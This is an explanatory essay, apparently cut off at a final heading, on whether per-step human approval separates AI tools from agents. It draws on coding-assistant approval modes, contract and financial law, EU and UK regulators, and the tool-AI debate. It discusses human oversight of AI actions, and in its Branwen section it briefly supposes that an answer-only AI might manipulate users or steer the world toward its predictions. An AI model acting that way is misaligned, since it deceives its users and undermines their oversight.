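# Human review of each step as the line between an AI tool and an AI agent

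## What does it mean to separate tools from agents by human review of each step?

An AI agent, in the loosest sense, is an AI system that takes actions towards a goal. It might run commands on a computer, send messages or make payments, whereas a plain chatbot only produces text for someone to read. People disagree about what more a system needs to count as an agent. In *Mind the Gap*, Osmond and Jego (2026) surveyed eleven regulatory and policy frameworks and found no widely adopted, binding legal definition. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) also starts from this lack of consensus in its guidance, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026).

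Some lawyers, companies and regulators call an AI system a tool if a person reviews each of its actions before it takes effect, and an agent if the system acts without that review. The idea is older than language models; a 1999 American model law on electronic transactions already referred to programs that act without review by an individual. Whether this is a good way to draw the line depends a lot on what happens inside these systems and on when a person can step in.

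### How a language model comes to act

A language model takes in text and produces text. It cannot open a file or spend money by itself. It can act when a developer wraps it in ordinary software that treats some of its output as requests.

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the loop in Codex CLI, a coding assistant from OpenAI that runs on the user's own machine. The software first assembles a prompt containing the user's message, some standing instructions and a list of operations the model may request, such as running a command or searching the web. It sends the prompt to the model, which replies with either a final answer or a request for one of the listed operations. If the reply is a request, the software carries it out, adds the result to the end of the prompt, and sends the longer prompt back to the model. This cycle repeats until the model gives a final answer.

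In Bolin's running example, a user wants an architecture diagram in a project's README file. The model's first request is for the command that prints the file. The software runs the command and feeds the contents back, and the model now has the file's text in front of it when it produces its next output. Eventually a message comes back to the user to report that the diagram is in place. One instruction can set off hundreds of these requests before the user hears anything. (Developers call the operations on the list "tools", which has nothing to do with the contrast between tools and agents and causes a fair amount of confusion.)

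When the model requests a command, the software shows it to the user in an approval prompt and runs it only if the user agrees. Claude Code, a similar coding assistant from Anthropic, has a Manual mode that works this way. According to Anthropic's documentation, the program stops for approval before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. The approval prompt is part of the surrounding software, so the same model can be used with or without it.

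### The per-step test

In *When AI agents act without understanding*, a column for the Thomson Reuters Institute, Martin (2025) distinguishes an "agentic workflow" from a "true AI agent". In the workflow, AI may draft emails, analyse data or suggest actions, but a person has to review and approve each step. The true agent plans and carries out several steps by itself, adapts when conditions change, and finishes the task without constant human intervention.

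Under the per-step test, a system is a tool if a person examines each step and can refuse it before it takes effect, and an agent otherwise. A step is one action, such as a command, a message or a payment.

Martin states the rule inconsistently. In one paragraph he asks for human oversight "at key decision points" and then for approval of every step. A travel assistant that searches, compares and reserves without asking, and stops only before it pays, meets the first requirement but not the second. Requiring approval of every step is more useful as a definition, because people will disagree about which decision points are key. Martin also wrote in August 2025 that true agents did not exist yet; he had tried products such as ChatGPT Operator and Manus and thought it reckless to give them serious work. That is a judgement about competence, whereas under the per-step test a system that nobody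 reviews is an agent even if it is incompetent. Coding assistants that work for hours without approval have since become ordinary products.

Many people reject the test. Osmond and Jego argue that running in a repeating loop is what makes a system an agent. In their sense, a very advanced model that only writes text has no agency, while a smaller, older model has a lot of it once a developer puts it in a loop with permission to write to a database. On this view, an approval prompt doesn't determine whether the system is an agent, although their proposed definition mentions "minimal human intervention", which makes human review relevant again. IMDA describes four levels of human involvement, and it still calls the system an agent at the most closely supervised level, where a person reviews and approves every action.

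### Design, configuration and practice

Even if one accepts the test, "a person reviews each step" can still mean that the system cannot act without review, that its current settings make it wait for review, or that someone actually reviews each step. People often switch between these readings, which soon lead to different answers about whether a system is a tool or an agent.

A system is under review by design if its output can reach the world only through a person. A chatbot with no connection to any mail account can write an email, but somebody has to copy the text and send it, and no setting changes that. Most assistants that run commands are not limited in this way. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, part of the Codex documentation, separates what the program can do from when it needs approval. The sandbox limits where it can write and whether it can reach the network, and the approval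 policy determines when it must stop and ask. Users can turn off the approval prompts and keep the sandbox. If they combine a read-only sandbox with no prompts, Codex never asks for approval and cannot change anything.

The approval policy is a setting that is easy to change. In Claude Code, the user can switch modes during a session by pressing Shift+Tab, and switching to "auto mode" needs no confirmation. In auto mode, a second model, a classifier, checks actions in place of the user and blocks those that look dangerous. The approval prompt for a command can include an option to approve it and switch to auto mode, after which most steps run without asking the user.

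Companies change the setting too. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* described Claude Code as asking the user by default before it ran commands or changed files. From 14 August, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), new sessions on several subscription plans began in auto mode unless the user had already chosen otherwise, and later versions extended this to every plan. By the company's figures, a quarter of interactive sessions were already starting in a mode that bypasses the prompts. If configuration determines whether a program is a tool or an agent, the new default turned a tool into an agent without changing its ability to run commands. An organisation's administrator can also turn auto mode off for everyone, and to an employee who cannot reverse that, the setting can seem like part of the program's design.

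Practice is about what the reviewer does. A user can press "approve" without reading a word, and this may well be common, since users of Claude Code accept 97% of the permission prompts they see. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, argues in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that if an operator accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the process is in effect automated. One of its examples is a risk-scoring system that police in Durham, in northern England, deployed in 2017 to sort suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final decision on custody or rehabilitation, but in practice they frequently followed the score.

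### Five test cases

The three readings are easier to compare on fixed examples.

- A chatbot drafts an email. The user copies it into a mail program and sends it.
- A coding assistant asks the user before it runs any command.
- The same coding assistant runs with approval switched off.
- A purchasing assistant proposes a plan for restocking an office, with products, sellers and a spending limit. A person approves the plan once, and the assistant then places the orders and pays.
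- A program with no AI in it reorders printer paper whenever the count in the stockroom falls below twenty boxes.

| Case | Design: can it act without review? | Configuration: do its settings make it wait? | Practice: does a person examine each step? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email chatbot | Tool | Tool | Tool if the user reads the draft |
| Coding assistant, approval on | Agent | Tool | Tool while the user reads each command |
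| Coding assistant, approval off | Agent | Agent | Agent |
| Purchasing assistant, plan approved once | Agent | Agent | Agent, however carefully the person read the plan |
| Stock program without AI | Acts unreviewed, but is not AI | Acts unreviewed, but is not AI | Acts unreviewed, but is not AI |

The coding assistant with approval switched off is the only case that is easy to classify. With approval on, the assistant is an agent by design, because its software can run commands without review as soon as someone changes a setting, but it is a tool by configuration. In practice, it may switch between the two within an afternoon, depending on whether the user is paying attention to the commands. A court or a regulator could establish the design and configuration from the software and its settings, but would need evidence about the user to classify the assistant by how it was used in practice.

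The practice reading looks more plausible as a rule about what precautions to take than as a rule about what kind of thing a system is. If a system is a tool only when someone really examines its output, then the email chatbot, which cannot send anything, becomes an agent whenever its user forwards a draft unread. Hardly anyone would describe it that way. The EDPS seems to see this difficulty, since it says expressly that it is not classifying systems that only make recommendations as automated decision-makers. It proposes that where operators rely heavily on the recommendations, the organisation using the system should treat it as if it were operating autonomously and arrange oversight to match.

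Whether a person reviewed each of the purchasing assistant's steps depends on what counts as a step. Nobody reviewed the individual orders, but somebody reviewed the whole plan, perhaps more carefully than they would have read thirty separate prompts. Claude Code also offers plan approval, and a user who accepts a plan chooses whether the edits then go ahead in auto mode or come up for approval one by one. A person's approval of a plan therefore does not show whether anyone reviewed the actions that followed.

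No human reviews the stock program's steps, so review alone cannot exclude it from the category of agents. Excluding it depends on the word "AI", which needs its own definition. Not every source excludes such programs. IMDA concentrates on agents that run on generative models but notes that software agents are an old concept and that some follow deterministic rules. The EDPS counts programs built on predefined rules among automated decision systems.

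### What hangs on the label

Writers on oversight often use other terms for these arrangements. A human is in the loop if the system cannot take a step until that person approves it. A human is on the loop if the system acts by itself while the person watches and can interrupt. A human is out of the loop if nobody approves or watches the system's actions as they happen, even if somebody checks the records later. These terms are also used loosely. *Humans in the loop*, by Wagner, Kuebler and Zalnieriute, applies "in the loop" to any design that integrates human oversight, intervention and collaboration into automated decision-making, which is much broader than approval of each step. A company that advertises a human in the loop may mean much less than review of each step.

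Legal duties can depend on whether a human reviews what an AI system does. Article 22 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, restricts decisions about people that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. Organisations therefore have a reason to show that a human was involved. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD), says that an organisation cannot escape the article by fabricating human involvement, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the outcome. Solicitors Journal's *Agentic AI Is acting, but the law still assumes humans* places duties earlier, at the point when an organisation chooses to let an agent act without prior review.

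It is harder to tell from the label "tool" or "agent" who is liable for what a system does. Whoever decides to use a tool seems responsible for its output, and responsibility seems less clear once a system has acted by itself. But in law an agent is roughly someone with authority to act on another's behalf, and a system does not gain that status because engineers call it an agent. A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, makes this point about work by the legal scholar Noam Kolt, who regards AI agents as actors, not tools. The reviewer thinks the line between actors and tools may be fine and need careful drawing.

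The label can also determine whether someone may use a system. PYMNTS's *eBay Blocks Use of AI 'Buy-For-Me' Agents* reported that eBay changed its user agreement, effective 20 February 2026. The old text, which Value Added Resource's *eBay Explicitly Bans AI "Buy For Me" Agents* printed alongside the new one, already barred robots and other automated means of access without eBay's permission. The new text adds examples, including buy-for-me agents and "any end-to-end flow that attempts to place orders without human review". The clause is unclear about whether a customer who approved the purchasing assistant's plan has reviewed enough or must also review each order. Even a customer who reviews every order may be violating the agreement, because the sentence can be read as banning buy-for-me agents with or without review.

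## Where did the idea come from?

eBay's phrase "without human review" resembles wording that American lawyers settled on in 1999, when companies were already letting their computers place orders with each other. People worried about future AI drew a separate line between tools and agents in 2011 and 2012. Neither group seems to have borrowed from the other, and they had nearly opposite aims. The lawyers wanted a missing human review to make no difference to whether a contract was valid, while the AI writers thought it might make a great difference to whether a machine was safe.

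### Orders that nobody reads

In the 1990s, a car maker's computer could order parts from a supplier's computer whenever stocks ran low, and the supplier's computer could accept the order and start the shipment. A contract requires an agreement between the parties, but nobody at either company had read the order or even known about it. A company that regretted the deal might therefore argue that it had never agreed.

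The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), or UETA, a model statute for American states to adopt, ruled out that argument. It defines an "electronic agent" as a computer program or other automated means used independently to start an action or respond to electronic records, in whole or in part, "without review or action by an individual". Section 14 allows two parties' electronic agents to form a contract even if no individual knew what the agents were doing. According to the official comments, the necessary human intention comes from programming and using the machine.

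In their comments, the drafters describe an electronic agent as "a tool" of the person who employs it, and they hold that person responsible for the results because a tool has no will of its own. One of their examples, a computer that issues a purchase order when it receives inventory figures within set limits, is nearly the same as the stock program that reorders printer paper. Section 9 attributes such an order to the person whose computer sent it, just as it would if an employee had typed it.

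The drafters thought that developments in artificial intelligence might produce electronic agents able "to act autonomously, and not just automatically" while the Act was still in use, and they expected courts to read the definition accordingly.

UETA does encourage one kind of human check, by the customer. Suppose someone orders from a seller's electronic agent and types 1,000 instead of 100. The customer can undo the order if the system offered no chance to prevent or correct the mistake, provided that the customer reports it promptly, returns the goods as instructed and has not benefited from them. The comments suggest that sellers add a confirmation screen. This resembles the approval prompt in a coding assistant, but it guards against the customer's typing errors and does not supervise the machine. The screen is optional, and a seller who omits it only risks losing the sale.

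In 2000, Congress passed the E-SIGN Act, which defines an electronic agent almost exactly as UETA does but specifies that the review must be missing "at the time of the action or response". So if a person approves the purchasing assistant's plan in the morning and the assistant places the orders unwatched in the afternoon, it is an electronic agent in the afternoon, however carefully the person read the plan. UETA lacks this phrase, which leaves a little more room to argue that the morning approval counts as review.

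Another provision in the U.S. Code's *Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce* chapter protects contracts made by electronic agents, as long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound", but does not specify when it is. Baker McKenzie, a law firm, wrote in 2026 that the definition of an electronic agent seems broad enough to cover modern AI agents and that courts still have room to decide when to attribute an agent's action to a person.

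The wording closest to the per-step test comes from a treaty, the *United Nations Convention on the Use of Electronic Communications in International Contracts*. Article 4(g) defines an "automated message system" as one that acts without review or intervention by a person "each time an action is initiated or a response is generated". The General Assembly adopted the treaty in 2005. UNCITRAL, the UN's trade law commission, published it with an explanatory note in 2007, and it came into force in March 2013.

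"Each time" is ambiguous, but it seems to mean only that a person does not review every action. If it meant that no action is ever reviewed, a single routine check would take a system outside the definition. The first reading fits Article 12, which protects contracts where no person reviewed "each of the individual actions". It also fits the explanatory note, which accepts semi-automated systems, in which some actions wait for a person, as long as at least one of the systems involved can complete its task without human review. A company whose manager reads only the orders above €10,000 is therefore probably still using an automated message system.

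UNCITRAL also dropped the word "agent". Its explanatory note calls "electronic agent" a convenient expression but rejects the comparison with a sales agent. Agency law sometimes limits a principal's liability when a human agent misbehaves, and UNCITRAL did not want the owner of a faulty computer to have that defence.

### The word "necessary"

In 2024 UNCITRAL adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting, later published with a Guide for legislators (UNCITRAL, 2025). The Model Law defines an automated system as a computer system "capable of" acting without "the necessary review or intervention" by a human being. According to paragraph 28 of the Guide, the drafters added "necessary" so that a system would not fall outside the definition solely because humans oversee it. The word therefore refers to review the system needs in order to act, not review it ought to have.

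The words "capable of" in the Model Law's definition have a similar effect. UETA, E-SIGN and the 2005 treaty all describe a program that someone "uses" without review, so their definitions depend on what people do with the program. The Model Law's definition depends instead on what the system can do, which is close to the design reading of the per-step test.

To see the difference, suppose instead that the purchasing assistant's user confirms every order before it goes out but could switch the confirmation off.

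| Text | Its term | Wording on review | Is the assistant covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UETA, 1999 | Electronic agent | "without review or action by an individual" | Probably not |
| E-SIGN, 2000 | Electronic agent | adds "at the time of the action or response" | Probably not |
| UN Convention, 2005 | Automated message system | no review "each time" | Probably not |
| Model Law, 2024 | Automated system | "capable of" acting without "necessary" review | Yes |

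The Guide describes the new definition as building on the 2005 one and consistent with it. That's hard to accept for the assistant, because its user reviews every order and the 2005 definition describes systems without such review. UNCITRAL may have thought of the new wording as a clarification, but it changes which systems the definition covers.

One advantage of the new line is that an assistant doesn't enter or leave the category whenever its user changes a setting or stops paying attention. But the definition doesn't specify whose ability to change the system matters in deciding what it is "capable of", or how much effort the change may take before the system stops counting as capable. If a vendor sells an assistant with a confirmation step that no customer can remove, it seems natural to treat the assistant as incapable of placing orders without review, even though the vendor's engineers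 could remove the step in an afternoon.

The Model Law covers the stock program too, because it includes systems that always give the same output for the same input. It avoids the term "artificial intelligence". It also avoids "autonomous" and "decision", because those words might suggest that a machine has an independent will. The Guide describes automated systems as tools with no will or legal personality, so an unreviewed system was still legally a tool twenty-five years after UETA.

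### What the label did

In all four laws, the definition exists mainly to keep contracts valid. Under Article 5 of the Model Law, a court cannot refuse to enforce a contract solely because no person reviewed the actions that formed it. It can still refuse on other grounds, such as fraud or an illegal purpose.

Article 7 determines whose act a machine's action is. If the parties have agreed on a procedure for attribution, it applies. Otherwise the action belongs to the person who uses the system for that purpose, even if they didn't know about the individual operations or the outcome surprised them. That person can be hard to identify when a company orders through an assistant that runs on somebody else's platform. The Guide suggests looking at factors such as who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited from the action. It treats who must pay for any damage as a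 later question for other law.

Article 8 makes an exception to this for some unexpected actions. Suppose that an office has bought twenty boxes of paper a month for years, and its assistant one day orders 20,000. The seller cannot rely on the order if the office could not reasonably have expected it and the seller knew, or should have known, that the office did not expect it. A new seller that did not know the office's habits might therefore be able to enforce the order. The exception does not depend on whether anybody reviewed the order. Countries that adopt the Model Law can leave Article 8 out, since UNCITRAL put it in square brackets to mark it as optional.

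Paragraph 28 states that the Model Law does not itself require human oversight, and Article 2 leaves other laws free to require it. UNCITRAL considered but did not adopt a duty on operators to ensure that their systems comply with the law and a duty to disclose information about those systems. It held back because it did not want separate bodies of contract law for deals made by people and by machines. Under Article 10, a party still cannot excuse breaking a rule by pointing out that an automated system did it.

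So electronic contract law is a weaker precedent for the per-step test than its wording suggests. Legislators have recognised a category of systems that act without human review since 1999, but they defined it to establish that using such a system should not count against a contract.

This may also explain why nobody needed very careful wording. If the purchasing assistant falls outside the 2005 definition because its user confirmed each order, the user is still bound, since confirming an order is an ordinary way of making a contract. The result in a borderline case is therefore much the same whether or not the definition covers it. If a legislature used the same definition to require registration, testing or supervision, companies would have reason to dispute borderline cases, and a company could try to avoid the requirements by adding an approval prompt that its customers click through.

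Businesses can also write rules about review into their own contracts. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) provides clauses they can use, written for the European Law Institute (ELI) in collaboration with UNCITRAL. It is a May 2026 working draft that the institute has not approved. The draft reuses the Model Law's definition, and under its terms the parties promise not to challenge a deal solely because no authorised human supervised the system that made it.

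The draft creates some duties, though it does not require anyone to approve individual orders. Before the system acts, each party must make sure its settings match the limits in the contract. After it acts, a party may be able to disown an "unexpected outcome". The draft offers three definitions, based on the limits in the contract, on what the parties could reasonably expect, or on the objectives the user gave the system. In one version of the attribution clause, a party that wants to disown an order must give prompt notice or remain bound by it. A company can't give prompt notice of an order that nobody has looked at, so this version gives it a good reason to check orders soon after the system places them.

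### When the same kind of line brings duties

European financial law draws a similar line and attaches duties to it. The EU's main directive on financial markets, MiFID II, dates from 2014 and has applied since 2018. It defines algorithmic trading as trading in which a computer algorithm automatically determines features of an order, such as its timing, price or quantity, "with limited or no human intervention". The definition excludes systems that only pass orders along to a trading venue.

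A firm that trades this way has to notify its regulator. It also needs trading limits, controls that prevent erroneous orders, testing, monitoring and a plan for when its systems fail. More detailed rules require a "kill" function that can immediately cancel all of the firm's outstanding orders. Contract law does not displace these rules. UNCITRAL's Guide expressly leaves financial market regulation in force, and the 2005 treaty excludes trades on regulated exchanges.

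MiFID II supports the per-step test better than any of the contract laws do, since it shows that legislators can make extra duties depend on how little a human intervenes. The support is only partial, because "limited" intervention is a matter of degree and the per-step test is yes-or-no. Under a later EU regulation, intervention counts as limited or absent if an automated system makes decisions at any stage of initiating, generating, routing or executing an order according to parameters set in advance. On its face, a trader who clicks "send" on an order whose price and timing the algorithm has chosen may still be engaged in algorithmic trading, because the definition depends on what the machine determined.

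The directive requires a firm to limit in advance what its algorithm can do, watch it as it runs and be able to stop it. It does not require a person to approve each order, which would be unworkable for a firm that sends thousands a second.

### Tool AI

The idea's other origin, unrelated to contracts, is a debate about AI safety. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a long critique of the Singularity Institute, a small non-profit that worked on the dangers of superhuman AI and is now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reprints his complaint that the institute neglected the distinction between "tool" and "agent" AI. He had already raised the idea in 2011, in an exchange with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype.

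Karnofsky's example was Google Maps. It is far better than he is at planning routes, but it doesn't try to maximise a "utility", or score for how the world turns out. It works out a route and displays it, and the driver can follow, change or ignore it. Karnofsky thought that even a very powerful AI could work this way.

He set out the difference as two short procedures. Both begin by calculating which action would do best on some measure, given the available data. The agent then carries out that action. The tool instead summarises the calculation for the user, including the action it found, its probable effects and other actions that would score well. The two programs could share nearly all their code.

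Karnofsky knew that people might build agents anyway to get ahead of their rivals, which he thought would be reckless. He thought tools would probably come first and could help people work out how to make agents safe. He was fairly accurate about the order, since the first language models that the general public used in large numbers only displayed text, and products that run commands for hours came later. But turning a tool into an agent was easy, because a developer only had to add the loop. If a single step in a program separates tools from agents, then "tool" describes how people have set up a system for now, and we can infer little from it about what the system could do later.

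The per-step test is looser than Karnofsky's distinction. His tool carries out nothing, while a coding assistant with approval prompts runs commands once the user agrees, and may be two hundred commands into pursuing a goal. The user also gets less information, because an approval prompt often shows only one command, whereas Karnofsky wanted the tool to show its whole recommendation, with the expected consequences and the alternatives. Anyone who uses his argument to defend approval prompts should explain why less information is enough.

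Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, replied in 2012 that the tool would be much harder to build safely than Karnofsky supposed. A route is easy to judge because the driver already knows what a good route is. For a harder request, such as a plan for curing a disease, there are too many possible plans to examine them all. The system would have to search selectively, using a rough approximation of what the user wants, and the user might not be able to follow the reasoning behind its answer. Even choosing which consequences to summarize requires a good idea of what people care about. In the discussion that followed, Yudkowsky pointed to the winning entry in the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings. The entry blended 107 algorithms, and anybody would struggle to explain why it predicted a particular rating.

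A system that only gives answers can also do harm through them. For example, a forecast that a bank will fail may start the run that brings it down. Yudkowsky concluded that making a powerful tool safe would take much the same expertise as making a powerful agent safe, so Karnofsky's distinction did not make the institute's work unnecessary.

The value of review depends mainly on whether people can check a proposal more easily than they could have produced it. A user who could not have written a command may still see that it deletes a folder, and a program can check a mathematical proof that no human could have found. Yudkowsky's argument is strongest where there is no such check and the reviewer has to rely on the system's own account of what will happen. It shows that the power to refuse a proposal helps only as far as the reviewer understands it, not that review is useless. The per-step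 test doesn't require that understanding, unless "examines" is taken to include it.

### Why tools might not stay tools

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that tools would lose out to agents even if the tools were safer. The word "want" in the title is a joking reference to the incentives that lead people to build and buy agents.

Half of his argument is economic. People generally want something done, and information is only a step towards it. Google Maps gives directions but the driver still has to drive, while the passenger in a self-driving car just names the airport. Having a person approve every action also costs money and slows the work. If a task takes 300 commands and the user spends ten seconds on each, approval alone takes 50 minutes. A competitor who skips approval finishes sooner and can run many such tasks at once.

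The other half of Branwen's argument is that a system able to choose actions will also learn and reason better, because it can choose which data to collect, run experiments, look things up and decide how long to work on a problem. A tool that has to wait for humans to supply its information can do none of this by itself. So an organisation that insists on tools would fall behind both in getting things done and in the quality of its answers.

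He also doubted that confining a system to answering questions would make it safe. Such a system might manipulate its users into asking easy questions, or favour changes in the world that make its predictions come true more often. Even if the system behaved perfectly, people could still misuse its answers.

Branwen's economic argument has mostly proved right. Claude Code's new default is a clear example of a company moving away from approval prompts. This is good evidence about software, where mistakes are often easy to reverse, but weaker evidence about bank transfers or surgery, where customers, insurers and regulators may insist that a person decides.

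The argument about intelligence is good evidence against Karnofsky's pure tool, but weaker evidence against human review in general. An assistant can read files, run tests and learn from the results inside a sandbox without approval, but still need a person to approve sending an email or spending money. It would keep most of the advantages Branwen describes. Under the per-step test it would still be an agent, because running a test is a step and nobody reviewed it.

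Branwen's conclusion that tools are unstable also depends on the rules staying the same. Trading is a useful comparison, since firms there had strong reasons to remove people from the handling of individual orders and largely did so. European legislators accepted the automation and made the firms responsible for limits, monitoring and a way to stop the system, rather than trying to bring back human review of each order.

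## How do laws and regulators define an AI agent?

European legislators made the duties of trading firms depend partly on how little a person intervenes in an order. Regulators who have written about AI agents since late 2025 mostly define them by what a system can do, and they treat human review as something an organisation can add to an agent or leave out. For example, nearly every official text classes a coding assistant as an agent even if it asks its user before it runs any command, whereas the per-step test classes it as a tool for as long as those prompts stay on.

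### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, a binding law adopted in 2024, does not define "agent". *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) says this was deliberate. The Act regulates AI systems regardless of their internal design, so legislators do not have to revise it whenever engineers find a new way to build one.

Whether the Act covers an agent therefore depends on the definition of an "AI system" in Article 3(1). The system must be machine-based and "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy". It "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", so a system that never adapts can still qualify. It must have an explicit or implicit objective and infer from its input "how to generate outputs". Those outputs, such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, must be able to influence a physical or virtual environment.

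The coding assistant easily meets most of this definition. It infers which command to propose next from the user's request and what it has read so far. The command is an output, and running it can change files.

The approval prompt could matter only to the part of the definition about autonomy. Recital 12, in the Act's explanatory preamble, describes autonomy as "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement" and some capability to operate without human intervention. Nannini and colleagues read "varying levels" of autonomy as covering the whole range, from agents that need confirmation for each action to fully autonomous ones. This reading contradicts an argument a company might make, that its assistant has no independence of action if a person approves every command.

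Their reading seems clearly better, because the person who approves a command did not choose it. If approval removed all autonomy, an ordinary chatbot would have none either, since it only writes text for somebody to use or ignore. Yet Article 50 of the Act requires providers to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI system, which would make little sense if chatbots fell outside its definition of an AI system.

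Recital 12 also excludes systems that automatically carry out rules written entirely by people, so the stock program is not an AI system, but the email chatbot is. A test based only on human review would class the stock program as an agent and the chatbot as a tool. The results differ because Article 3(1) classifies systems by how they produce their output, and the per-step test classifies them by what happens to the output afterwards.

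Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission’s preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question*, reported that Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, had asked the Commission to clarify its position and warned that the definition in Article 3(1) may not capture the actions agents take autonomously. The wording gives him some support, because its examples are all things a system might tell someone, not actions like deleting a file or sending a payment. But the list begins with "such as", so it is open-ended, and a model's request to delete a file is itself content and arguably a decision.

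### The Commission's answer

The European Commission has since addressed the question in its official FAQ on the Act, under the entry *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* The law firm ECIJA reported the updated entry in May 2026 in *European Commission confirms that AI brokers are subject to RIA* (2026). (The note's title uses "brokers" where its text uses "agents".) In the entry, the Commission acknowledges that people use the term inconsistently but finds broad agreement on two abilities. An agent can take in and process input from its environment, and it can "execute actions based on this processing" that may affect that environment.

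The Commission's example of such an action is "issuing function calls". A function call is a structured request that a model sends to the software around it. In the coding assistant, the model issues the call before the approval prompt appears, and a user who refuses only stops the software from carrying it out. If issuing the call counts as acting, the assistant has already acted by the time the user sees the prompt. The Commission may not have meant the example so strictly, but the assistant is still an agent on a looser reading, because the description concerns what a system can do and contains nothing about human review.

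In the FAQ, the Commission concludes that agents are not a separate category under the Act, and that the existing definitions of AI systems and general-purpose AI models are enough to cover them. It says an agent will "typically" be an AI system, since it usually combines a general-purpose model with some kind of interface, but that it cannot be more precise about a term with no legal definition. The Commission also calls its views on agents preliminary, and the FAQ does not bind the courts, which have final authority over what the Act means.

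Under the AI Act, a product's obligations therefore depend mainly on its purpose and very little on whether it is called an agent. Smith's *AI Agents Under EU Law*, a shorter version of the paper he co-wrote, contrasts an agent that screens CVs with one that summarises meeting notes. The first is high-risk and brings heavy obligations, while the second brings only transparency duties, even though both could run on the same model in the same kind of loop. In the longer paper, coding agents fall under the transparency rules, and also under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, if their code goes into such products. Turning approval prompts on or off does not move an assistant between these groups.

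Autonomy does matter in one part of the Act, which places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". According to the FAQ, a model's level of autonomy and its use of outside software can decide whether the Commission designates it as such a model. But the designation applies to the model, and the approval prompt is part of the software around it. A company that trains a model usually cannot know whether another company's customers will leave their approval prompts on.

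EU consumer law may soon deal with some agents more directly. The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), proposed on 11 November, would replace the EU's directive on unfair commercial practices with a regulation. Dolejš, in the Czech trade press article *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, says the regulation would cover AI shopping agents. The Parliament and the Council have yet to take positions, so the text may change a good deal, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). As with eBay's user agreement, someone will have to decide whether any rule for shopping agents applies to an assistant whose customer confirms each order.

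### Instructions and review

The European Data Protection Supervisor's definition at first seems the closest official match for the test of whether a human reviews each step. The EDPS's *TechSonar Report 2025-2026* (2025), an annual forecast of technology trends, describes agentic AI as systems that pursue goals, not just isolated tasks, with little human interaction and above all "without step-by-step instructions".

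This is a rule about instructions, not approval. A person gives an instruction before a step to tell the system what to do, and reviews a step after the system has proposed it, when they can still stop it.

Suppose a user tells a coding assistant to add an architecture diagram to the README, then reads and approves each of the fifteen commands it proposes. She has reviewed every step, but she gave only one instruction and may not have known that half of those commands existed. Another user turns off the approval prompts and tells the assistant to run the tests, then to delete the old log, then to save the changes, and it carries out each order immediately. He has instructed every step and reviewed none of the commands the assistant wrote, although he could fairly say that dictating a simple step is as good as approving it.

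The per-step test makes the first user's assistant a tool and the second user's an agent. A test based on whether the user gives step-by-step instructions reverses those results. The EDPS also requires "limited human interactions", and fifteen approvals may be too many for that, so its definition doesn't clearly classify the first user's assistant. The reversal still shows why a lawyer shouldn't quote "without step-by-step instructions" as though the EDPS had endorsed a test based on approval.

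The EDPS also separates "AI agents" from "agentic AI", which makes the classification odder. It defines an AI agent as a single system that autonomously performs tasks and uses other software to reach simple goals. Agentic AI coordinates several such agents, handles the communication between them and divides up the work to reach larger goals. The EDPS gives the example of a medical system in which one agent reads scans, a second gathers the patient's records, a third suggests diagnoses and a fourth manages the other three.

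The EDPS lists code generation among the uses of individual AI agents. It adds that most practical applications are individual agents that work in controlled environments "with significant human oversight", and that "for this reason" they cannot count as agentic AI. The reason could be that they are individual agents, in which case human oversight has no effect on the label. It could also be the oversight, in which case the EDPS treats close supervision as a reason to withhold the term "agentic AI", but not "AI agent". On either reading, a coding assistant that asks before every command is an AI agent but not agentic AI.

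In November 2025 the EDPS wrote that nobody had yet implemented genuinely autonomous agentic AI that could manage complex business processes. This part of its report dated quickly. By May 2026 Singapore's IMDA was saying that several agents commonly work together, and describing the usual ways to arrange them. A coding assistant that passes part of its work to other agents might move from one EDPS category to the other, even if its user still approves every command.

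The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), distinguishes more explicitly between instruction and review. When it launched its study of agentic AI, the ICO (2026) quoted an executive director, William Malcolm, who expected such systems to "make decisions and take actions independently". The study's summary describes agentic AI more cautiously, as generative AI (a subject already familiar to the ICO) combined with additional software and new ways of interacting with the world.

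In the body of the study, the ICO expects agentic systems to be able, "to some extent", to work with many kinds of input, make plans or do something like reasoning, take actions, and learn or remember. It then lists several measures researchers use to compare systems, two of which fit the users above well. "Autonomy" includes how little human input a system needs, whether to oversee the task or to make it work correctly. "Underspecification" is how far the system can reach a goal without being told how. The first user's assistant has little autonomy in this sense and a lot of underspecification.

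Both are matters of degree, so a system can have little of one and still belong in the category. The ICO says that programmers already use agents to support coding. Its examples of current and emerging uses of agents also include a system that asks the user to pick from recommended purchases. The coding assistant with approval prompts clearly belongs in the same category.

The ICO's study also covers the other test cases. It leaves out chatbots that run on a language model but have no connection to outside software, although it has seen companies call them "AI agents", so the email chatbot is not an agent. Its example of an agent in the older, computing sense is automatic stock management and ordering, which is almost exactly what the stock program does. The ICO accepts that this is a kind of agent, but it excludes agents that are much more limited, perform one specific task and cannot learn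 new approaches. The stock program therefore falls outside the study because it is too simple, not because it runs without human review.

### Approval as part of the agent

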